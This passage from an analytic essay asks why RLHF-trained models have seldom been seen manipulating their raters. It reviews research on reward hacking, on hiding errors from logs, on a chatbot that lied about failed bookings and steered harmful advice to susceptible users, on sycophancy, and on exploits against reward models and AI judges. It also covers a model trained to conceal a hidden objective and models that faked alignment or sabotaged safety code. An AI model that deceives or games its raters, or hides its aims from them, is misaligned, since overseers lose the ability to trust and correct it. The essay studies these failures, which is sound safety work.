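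Neither hack required a user to believe anything false. This is mild evidence that models find flaws in the system that processes human feedback before they find ways to deceive the people who give it. But these people were users, who can see whether code works, not paid raters. Cursor also reports that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent in a test of the new training, though they would also fall if users noticed fewer of the model's mistakes. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, which reassuring language alone would be less likely to cause.

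The experiment by Wen and colleagues is evidence against this view. Training small models at research scale was enough to make evaluators accept more wrong programs. If supervision is shallow, models can evidently learn to mislead people with less optimization than companies now apply to coding.

Weak training therefore explains well why models have not learned strategies that they rarely sample and that pay off only after several unrewarded steps, such as building a rater's trust over a long conversation, but it does not explain well why they have not learned to give misleading answers that differ only slightly from what they already write. It also applies less well to newer models, because a short RLHF run no longer means that a model has had little reinforcement learning. If the habit of exploiting graders carries over from coding to other tasks, as the 43 percent increase suggests, a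 model that learned it in coding may try to exploit raters more often from the start of RLHF, and even a short run would then have examples to reinforce.

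## The view that rating tasks have been easy enough for honesty to win

A model may try to exploit its raters from the start of RLHF, but training reinforces these attempts only if they get higher ratings than honest answers. On this view, they seldom have been rated higher. People ask chat models for a recipe, an explanation of a common idea or a tidier version of an email. A capable model can do these tasks well, and an ordinary rater can usually tell when it hasn't, so the surest way to get a higher rating is to do the task better.

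### When misleading a rater pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the view depends on. Suppose a policy can either make an honest attempt at a task or write an answer designed to look right. Raters approve the honest attempt with probability q, the chance that it is correct. They approve the misleading answer with probability 1 − c, where c is the chance that they catch it. Honesty earns more when

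q > 1 − c.

| Case | q | c | Honest attempts approved | Misleading answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.9 | 0.4 | 90% | 60% |
| Hard task | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30% | 60% |
| Same hard task, stronger model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90% | 80% |
| Harder task, stronger model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | 80% |

The first two cases differ only in how often an honest attempt succeeds, but misleading the rater gets more reward than honesty in only one of them. The last two show why greater capability has no fixed effect. A stronger model gets more answers right on the same task, which raises q, but its wrong answers may also be harder to catch, and people will give it harder tasks.

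The illustration is too hard on honesty in one respect, because it assumes that raters catch every honest mistake. If they catch only a share h of them, they approve honest attempts with probability 1 − h(1 − q), and misleading pays only when

c < h(1 − q).

A policy therefore gains from misleading answers only if they are a good deal harder to catch than its honest mistakes, especially on tasks it can usually do. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rejected about 70 percent of wrong programs before RLHF and about 52 percent after it. If these figures are taken as rough values for h and c respectively, misleading answers benefit the policy only on problems that an honest attempt solves less than about 26 percent of the time. The corrected rerun of their other task also fits the view, since accuracy rose once the policy and the reward model could read the whole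 story.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The value of c depends on what the rater can see as well as on the rater's skill, though both versions of the illustration include only skill. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyzes a rater who judges sensibly but sees only a record of the work, such as a log, and has to guess from it what happened.

Let G be the true value of a piece of work and G_obs the value that the rater estimates from the record. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as true values, so it trains the policy to maximize the average of G_obs instead of G. The paper defines two ways this can go wrong, both by comparison with the policy that has the highest average G.

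- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the trained policy's work by more, on average, than they would overestimate the best policy's, and the trained policy looks better to them.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the trained policy's work by less than they would underestimate the best policy's, but the work is worse. The policy has paid a real cost to make a good impression.

The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Under this assumption, if RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. This amount must be larger for the preferred policy, because it looks better than the best policy but is worse. Raters must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate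 it less.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both failures for the podcast host Filan with a child who would rather play than clean. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which takes longer and gets in the way of their television. Emmons said deceptive inflation was deliberately defined so that the child doesn't need a model of his parents' minds. A policy that learns the behavior by trial and error, as the robot hand did, also counts.

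In one of the paper's worked examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads only the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally or with an added command that suppresses error messages.

| What happens after the drivers are in place | What the log shows about CUDA | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 |
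| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 |
| CUDA fails in the normal way | An error | −4 |
| CUDA fails with errors suppressed | Nothing | −4 − r |

Here r is the extra harm of hiding a failure. A log that says nothing about CUDA could mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability s, such a log looks worth

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r).

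A visible failure is worth −4, so a hidden one looks better whenever

s < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, RLHF favors hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83 percent sure of a hidden failure. Suppose the rater is only 50 percent sure and the installation works half the time. A normal attempt is then worth 3.5 on average. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3, but the rater overestimates it at 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

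Greater suspicion can cause the other failure. If CUDA installs only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. A normal attempt averages −2.5, and its log shows the rater what happened. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because the rater scores it higher on average than stopping.

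Developers can reduce these problems by accounting for the rater's blind spots during training. In small simulations, this method found the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had not, though the paper attributes one of the three to luck. The simulations used a synthetic rater and a few actions, with no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but show little about how often a chat model would behave this way.

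A missing observation lowers c however skilled or patient the rater is. A rater of ordinary chat sees the whole answer and can look up much of what it claims. Agents carry out many steps with software tools, but the rater does not see most of those steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must either rely on an agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the record of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who ordered food through an agent that controls a web browser. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held two.

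### How often raters miss errors

The closest measurement to ordinary chat rating comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that paid 475 crowd-workers to check single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of high-quality raters. Individual verdicts were right 75.1 percent of the time, and majority votes 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, human accuracy was 71.3 percent. With practice, individual accuracy over the full set rose to 82.7 percent in a later round. These figures count true sentences that raters rejected as well as false ones they accepted, so they do not measure c directly. But they show that checking even one sentence isn't always easy.

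Code is harder to evaluate, at least when a defect is not obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, even though they knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

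The success rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, and from 16.7 percent among beginners to 57.1 percent among advanced programmers. Participants' confidence was almost useless for spotting failures. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Fixing a defect takes time, so the gap doesn't show that slower checking would have caught more. The success rate rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did.

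In the simple version of the illustration, this study's average c of 0.39 means that honesty wins whenever the model is right more than 61 percent of the time. The threshold is 92 percent on the hardest task and 25 percent on the easiest. These conversions are rough, because the researchers chose the defects, and a model trained against the same people might produce ones that are easier or harder to catch. The spread between tasks is more useful, because it shows that c can vary widely within one kind of work and for the same group of people.

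Difficulty mattered just as much when people supervised browsing agents. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology company used an agent for three tasks. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes from a website, and ten of twelve at calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes. When participants in the later studies accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The groups were small, and people could steer the agent as well as judge it, so these results don't measure how often raters make mistakes.

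Long logs are hard even for trained readers to follow. *SearchAuditor* (2026) considers the logs of failed search-agent runs, which averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, too slow for people to read unaided. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science graduate students looked for the step at which a run had gone wrong. Two students examining the same run chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among three annotators on which steps contained errors.

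People agree much better on whether an agent succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students who followed a written list of criteria gave the same overall verdict on 89 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the agent. This supports the view that rating can stay manageable on complicated work, because a rater who only has to approve or reject a result doesn't need to find the step where it went wrong. However, high agreement doesn't rule out deception, since two people fooled by the same misleading report would also agree.

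### What AI assistance changes

If c is too low, developers can try to raise it by giving raters help. OpenAI did an early version of this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write critiques of code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, though they also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

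Later results depend heavily on the kind of help. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of crowd-workers different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on the sentences it was least sure about. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Once the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

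Better presentation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. The last interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident in the agent than before. However, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an assistant for checking court filings raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and made the work faster. Nobody had optimized those filings to get past the reviewers, so they are an easier case than the output of a policy trained on human feedback.

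Assistance may matter most for parts of the work that people would otherwise skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature journals. One of them remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which an AI reviewer found a possibly fatal flaw. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had over 63,000 agent steps to label, so a model drafted the labels and two people checked each failed run. Such an arrangement raises c only if the people really check the model's work. If the assistant shares the policy's mistakes, it is likely to miss them in the policy's answers.

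### Whether easy tasks explain the absence of manipulation

One objection to this view is that raters were already making mistakes on ordinary work. The critic models trained by McAleese and colleagues found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code. Jain and colleagues found that individual raters misjudged about one sentence in four. A company that collects ratings on a large scale must therefore have included many prompts on which a misleading answer could score higher than an honest attempt. Easy tasks would make manipulation rare but would not prevent it altogether.

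The first part of the reply is that an error raters miss does not necessarily earn a higher rating. A rater who overlooks a wrong date would have approved the right date too, so training does not favor the wrong one. Most of the errors in the "flawless" data may have been of this kind. They show that h is below 1, which in the fuller version of the illustration weakens the incentive to mislead.

The view also depends on how many prompts are easy. Suppose that 95 percent of prompts resemble the easy task in the table and 5 percent the hard one. Raters would approve 87 percent of a policy's answers if it were always honest and 60 percent if it always misled them. If it misled them only on the hard prompts, they would approve 88.5 percent. To gain those 1.5 percentage points, the policy must learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and honesty learned on the many easy prompts might carry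 over to the few hard ones.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. In methods such as GRPO, training compares answers to the same prompt, so a misleading answer that wins on a hard prompt gets its full advantage even if most other prompts are easy. A model that reasons before it answers can also easily tell hard prompts from easy ones. None of the studies above measured whether habits learned on easy prompts would outweigh the pressure to mislead on hard ones.

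The view therefore explains well why RLHF on everyday chat has mostly made answers better, and why the behaviors it has exaggerated, such as flattery, are mild. It does not explain why nobody has documented deliberate manipulation on the harder prompts, where the studies of code and agents suggest c can be very low. Its support also weakens as models take on work that raters see only through a log or report, unless developers raise c again with better tools or more expert raters.

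## The view that the way ratings are collected prevents it

On this view, raters are not manipulated because the way ratings are collected keeps the policy from reaching them. Even on prompts where a misleading answer could win, the model has almost no information about the person it would have to mislead. The rater of a commercial model is usually a stranger who follows written instructions, compares two answers and moves on to the next item. These comparisons are used to train a reward model, and during reinforcement learning the policy interacts only with the reward model.

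### An unknown rater

Take a trick that raises a rating by g when the rater is susceptible to it and lowers it by l when the rater is not. If a share s of raters is susceptible and the policy can't tell which ones, the trick pays only when

sg > (1 − s)l.

With g = 1 and l = 0.5, more than a third of raters must be susceptible for the trick to produce a net gain. If only 2 percent are, the trick must lose almost nothing with the other 98 percent. A policy that can recognize susceptible raters does not have to meet this condition, because it can use the trick only on them.

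Training the reward model on many raters at once has a similar effect. A manipulative answer that only a few raters would prefer scores lower than an honest one, though one that most would prefer still scores higher. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores estimates the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If 2 percent of raters would prefer the manipulative answer, it scores about 3.9 points lower than the honest one. If 60 percent would, it scores about 0.4 points higher.

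In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) expect, as Steinhardt does, that a model that knows nothing about its raters will exploit only what works on average. They note one exception in some early Anthropic research, where the raters held the conversations themselves and their messages could reveal something about them. Nobody has reported that the models used such clues. This is only weak evidence that anonymity is not the only barrier, because the models of 2022 may have been unable to exploit the clues anyway.

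### Guidelines, comparisons and audits

Other features of the pipeline are supposed to improve the rater's judgment.

- Guidelines: written criteria leave less room for a rater's own tastes. Contractors who compared answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI research model that cited web pages, had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. But guidelines also make raters more alike, so a gap in the criteria can become a weakness that all of them share. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that sycophancy often falls outside the criteria that developers think to include.
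- Side-by-side comparison: an honest answer can expose the false one next to it. In the misconceptions experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers usually chose the truth when it came with an explanation. However, both answers often come from the same policy. If it misleads one time in ten, a misleading answer meets an honest one in 90 percent of comparisons. If it misleads nine times in ten, that happens in only 10 percent.
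- No personal stake: praise for a poem means little to a rater who didn't write it. Lambert raises the question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, but it is impractical in long conversations, where someone has to choose an answer and reply to it in real time.
- Audits: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose standards drift. To find mistakes that all the raters share, an audit also needs items with known answers.

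Outsiders can't tell how strictly companies apply any of this. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and collection methods, and the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets that researchers can analyze typically contain the prompt, the answers, the rater's choice and often a timestamp. That leaves out the rater's workload, breaks and recent reading. Even the published cases are open to interpretation. Some researchers consider WebGPT's procedure careful, while others consider it ordinary crowd work with longer instructions.

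### What a frozen reward model changes

Developers usually freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, so its scoring stays fixed while the policy changes. If the reward model has errors of its own that are easier to find or yield more reward than the raters' errors, the policy drifts toward answers that people would immediately reject.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found extreme errors of this kind in a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that the model would score highly, then compared that text with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

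| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | — |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.78 | 100% |

The highest-scoring texts were repeated fragments and pieces of several languages, which a rater would recognize as nonsense. A reward model can therefore do very well on a benchmark and still give its highest scores to text that no person would approve.

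An ordinary RLHF run is unlikely to produce gibberish that scores well. Zhang and colleagues deliberately pushed their search outside natural language and used no KL penalty. Random strings scored badly, so a policy that starts with fluent answers would probably lose reward before it reached high-scoring gibberish.

Length is a much easier exploit for such a policy to find. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference data after swapping a growing share of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, which left no real preference in the data. Length is also less obviously a flaw because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a long answer can seem more thorough even to a careful reader. People may therefore be slowest to reject the exploits that a fluent policy finds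 most easily.

Freezing is also temporary. Lambert explains that developers want ratings of answers from a recent version of the model, and that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The policy cannot adapt to the raters within a stage. Fresh ratings between stages correct the reward model's own errors, but they don't remove exploits that raters like.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Some rewards involve no human rater. Developers can use verifiable rewards, or they can have a language model judge prose, either as a whole or against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). These signals reduce the reward a policy can get by fooling people, but the policy can exploit them too.

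In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training against a weak AI grader steadily increased the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger models rejected. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The most common grading mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion.

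A better grader didn't correct the flaws in the rubrics. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. A plausible reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9 percent depended on whether its claims were correct or whether it avoided unwanted content.

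This partly supports the view, because the policy exploited a written list rather than a person's weaknesses, and judges who read the answers as a whole could see that they had become worse. But those judges were advanced language models, and a rater without medical training might notice that the answers were longer without noticing that they contained more errors.

AI judges can also be manipulated. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which adding a short phrase, or even a single colon, to an answer earned it a high score. When Wu explicitly pressured 13 AI judges to change their choice, the median judge changed it 91.4 percent of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges can therefore protect people from manipulation while rewarding the policy just as much for learning it.

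### When the model knows its audience

Training on user feedback removes most of these barriers. Users write the prompts, care about the answers, follow no guidelines and often see only one answer. Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot might learn from this feedback.

The researchers built four simulated settings, in which a chatbot discussed personal problems, booked tickets, advised people who were considering something harmful, or talked about politics. Language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, they gave a thumbs up to the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and a thumbs down to the lowest-rated sixteenth, trained the chatbot on these labels and started again with new conversations. The main chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training.

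Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The booking tool always failed, but the simulated users couldn't see this and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.

In the setting about personal problems, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Background information about each user hinted at whether they were susceptible. Even when only 2 percent of users were, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. An online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of susceptible users matters more than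 their share, provided the model can tell them apart from the rest.

The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, in some runs as much as 75 percent of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behavior toward susceptible users, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
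- They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In other settings the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the filter had let through.

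These results fit the condition for an unknown rater, because the policy could limit its manipulation to the few people on whom it worked. They also weaken the explanation that models cannot tailor manipulation, since a small model learned to do so with a simple training method. However, that model only had to recognize a type of user, which is easier than predicting one person's mistakes. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it usually claimed that the harmful advice was good for the user and rarely stated a plan to exploit them. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is hard to say whether the manipulation was deliberate.

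The experiment had no comparison run in which anonymous raters gave equally exploitable feedback, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. It therefore shows what can happen without anonymity, but not how much anonymity has protected paid raters. The evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues were also anonymous to the model, yet they accepted more wrong answers after its training. Anonymity can explain why nobody has seen manipulation tailored to a particular rater, but it does little to prevent falsehoods that convince most people.

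### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a released product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably added to the problem, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

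The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive numbers. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

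OpenAI's account supports the view in one important respect. Its other reward signals had restrained sycophancy, and the problem grew when the company gave users' reactions more influence. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer training data, so these changes could have contributed too. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison that isolated the thumbs-up signal, or say how much its main reward signal relied on paid raters. User feedback also doesn't always produce flattery. Cursor's coding model, which learned from users' reactions too, found loopholes in how the company processed them.

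Memory also matters to this view because it gives a model information about the person it is talking to. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Combined with training on user feedback, memory could recreate the conditions in which the simulated chatbot learned to target people.

The episode is weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation. The behavior was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognize within days, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the model planned it. The positive user tests are more worrying, because users' approval alone cannot reveal subtler deception.

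### How much raters notice

Even paid raters who follow guidelines may not notice much about their own judgments. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the switch in 91 percent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some gave specific reasons for choosing the answer they had rejected.

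This failure is known as choice blindness. It casts doubt on audits that ask raters to justify their verdicts, because raters may give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the verdict. It doesn't show that the participants had chosen badly, because the swap came after the choice. A normal pipeline also contains no such swap.

Checks on the reward model can also miss errors in the ratings. When Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels, the accuracy of the smaller of his two reward models fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences reversed 40 percent of that model's preferences, while swapping those with the largest differences reversed 23 percent. A misleading answer is most likely to win when the scores are close, so manipulation could change many of the model's preferences with little drop in accuracy.

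In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters always have a preference to report. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9 percent of these pairs in one dataset and 35.7 percent in the other. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

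Randomness in ratings may offer some protection against manipulation, because it makes a trick less reliable. Sensitivity to wording is more dangerous, because a language model controls the wording. The more consistent half of participants also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent participants changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

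The harm ratings concerned prompts rather than a model's answers, so they do not measure how easily a policy could exploit anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The weakness they describe probably matters most for questions about values, where an audit has no correct answers to check ratings against.

### When raters choose correctly

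Unwanted behavior can get through RLHF even when the raters make no mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. They then trained it with RLHF, using GPT-4.1 instead of human raters to rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. But in 41.2 percent of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, compared with 0.1 percent in which only the rejected one did. The figures from a survey of people were similar, at 36.1 and 1.3 percent. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4 percent to nearly 100 percent.

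This happens because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why. Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and an interest in self-preservation. The effect occurred even when the reward model gave no extra reward for "AI", because answers containing "AI" were better. When the researchers removed the difference in quality, the bias stopped growing. Collecting new preference data over five rounds eventually suppressed the bias but slowed the improvement in answers.

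Anonymous raters, clear guidelines and side-by-side comparison offer little protection here, because the raters are doing what the developers asked. This is also not clearly manipulation of raters, since they chose the answers for their quality and the answers did not misrepresent that quality. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training would create one.

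## The view that the prediction rested on a mistaken picture of training

The model that Hahm and colleagues trained came to mention "AI" in nearly every answer, and nothing suggests that it was trying to earn a high score. Training reinforced the habit because the word happened to appear in good answers. Some researchers think most trained behavior arises this way. They believe the prediction of manipulation wrongly assumed that a model works out what earns reward and then pursues it, so the absence of manipulation needs no special explanation.

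Their case combines claims about how reward changes a model, what a language model has already picked up from human text, and whether understanding people is a step toward manipulating them. Any one of these claims could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Reward as a shaper of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such systems. In the training methods he had in mind, each update changes the model's parameters by

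η A ∇log π(y|x).

Here y is the model's answer to a prompt x, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. A measures how much better the reward was than expected, and η sets the size of the step. Reward enters only as a multiplier that determines how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the answer. The model does not have to represent the reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its computations are about trash, so the button reinforces those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reinforcement, but this gives it no motive to seize the button, because training has never reinforced plans about buttons. Turner answers the possible objection that the robot could think "putting trash away leads to reward" from the start by asking why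 it wouldn't just as easily think "putting trash away leads to blue walls" if the room had blue walls.

A common objection is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't make fitness their goal. Selection for reward also favors anything correlated with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, the only red one, training favors seeking red things as much as seeking reward.

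This answer works only if reward and good work always coincide in training, and with human raters they don't. Suppose a misleading answer scores half a point higher than an honest one on 5 percent of prompts. A model that aimed at ratings would average 0.025 points more per answer than an honest model, and training can act on that difference. A model with no notion of ratings could get the same extra reward by habitually sounding certain when it is unsure. Defenders of the prediction therefore don't have to claim that models want reward. Steinhardt's definition of deception requires only that fooling the supervisor is rewarded, and the robot hand fooled its evaluators without any such goal.

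Turner's argument matters more for deliberate manipulation. A habit tends to appear in situations like those that produced it. A model that aimed at ratings would also look for exploits that training had never rewarded and tailor them to the rater. If training mostly builds habits, misleading answers should be more common than tailored manipulation, which is roughly what researchers have found.

The essay does not analyze what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, an important gap that Turner pointed out himself. He has since conceded that this undermines one of his arguments. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimizer. He regards the reward hacking seen so far as models finding unintended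 solutions to their tasks rather than seeking the score for its own sake.

### Whether models come to aim at reward

In an early test in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude on a series of tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards, starting with flattery and moving on to more serious cheating. A final task, which they kept out of the training, let the model edit the code that computed its own reward, so any tampering would arise without direct training. The models tampered with the code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

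Turner counts this as support for his position. Cotra's argument suggests a different reading, because training can reinforce even a rare act. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she imagines a model that writes what look like routine instructions to its raters, telling them to enter a thumbs up as an attention check. Whatever led the model to try this, training would reinforce it as soon as it worked, unless people noticed and penalized it. She considers such acts more speculative than milder ways of exploiting raters' biases, partly because people would be more alarmed to discover them.

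The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to showing a reward optimizer as Turner defines one. In the task that required breaking a promise, the late version of the model usually gave up the work if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers had planted the model's beliefs about the grader but had not trained it to side with the grader. Turner would also want to see the model choose this way in many settings and try to influence the reward signal itself before calling it a reward optimizer.

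Other researchers have built a model that deliberately seeks high scores from its reward model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated a model that Anthropic had made earlier that year to test whether investigators could uncover a hidden objective. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 on documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases.

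After the second stage, the model also exploited the omitted biases more often. It had read about them, but training had never rewarded it for using them, so it had learned something broader than a set of separate habits. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, generalized less well.

The researchers next trained the model to hide its objective. Before this training, automated questioning often got the model to talk about the biases. Afterward, it almost never did, even when the questioner knew the objective. One internal feature still activated when the model exploited a bias, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether this would have led investigators to the objective.

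The researchers thus produced both the exploitation and the concealment, and only the spread to the omitted biases happened without reward. The experiment shows that a language model can acquire an aim directed at its reward model, a possibility Turner never ruled out. It can't show how often RLHF would create such an aim by accident, but it suggests that questioning a model would be a poor way to detect one it was hiding.

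A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues was closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's real training where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had neither prompted nor rewarded, such as faking agreement with its training goals, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary RLHF then improved the model's behavior in chat-like tests but left it misaligned in agentic ones.

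When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Defenders of the prediction can point out that exploiting a reward had led to deception nobody asked for. Their critics can reply that the same reward produced a much better-behaved model when the instructions changed, so reward alone did not determine how the model behaved.

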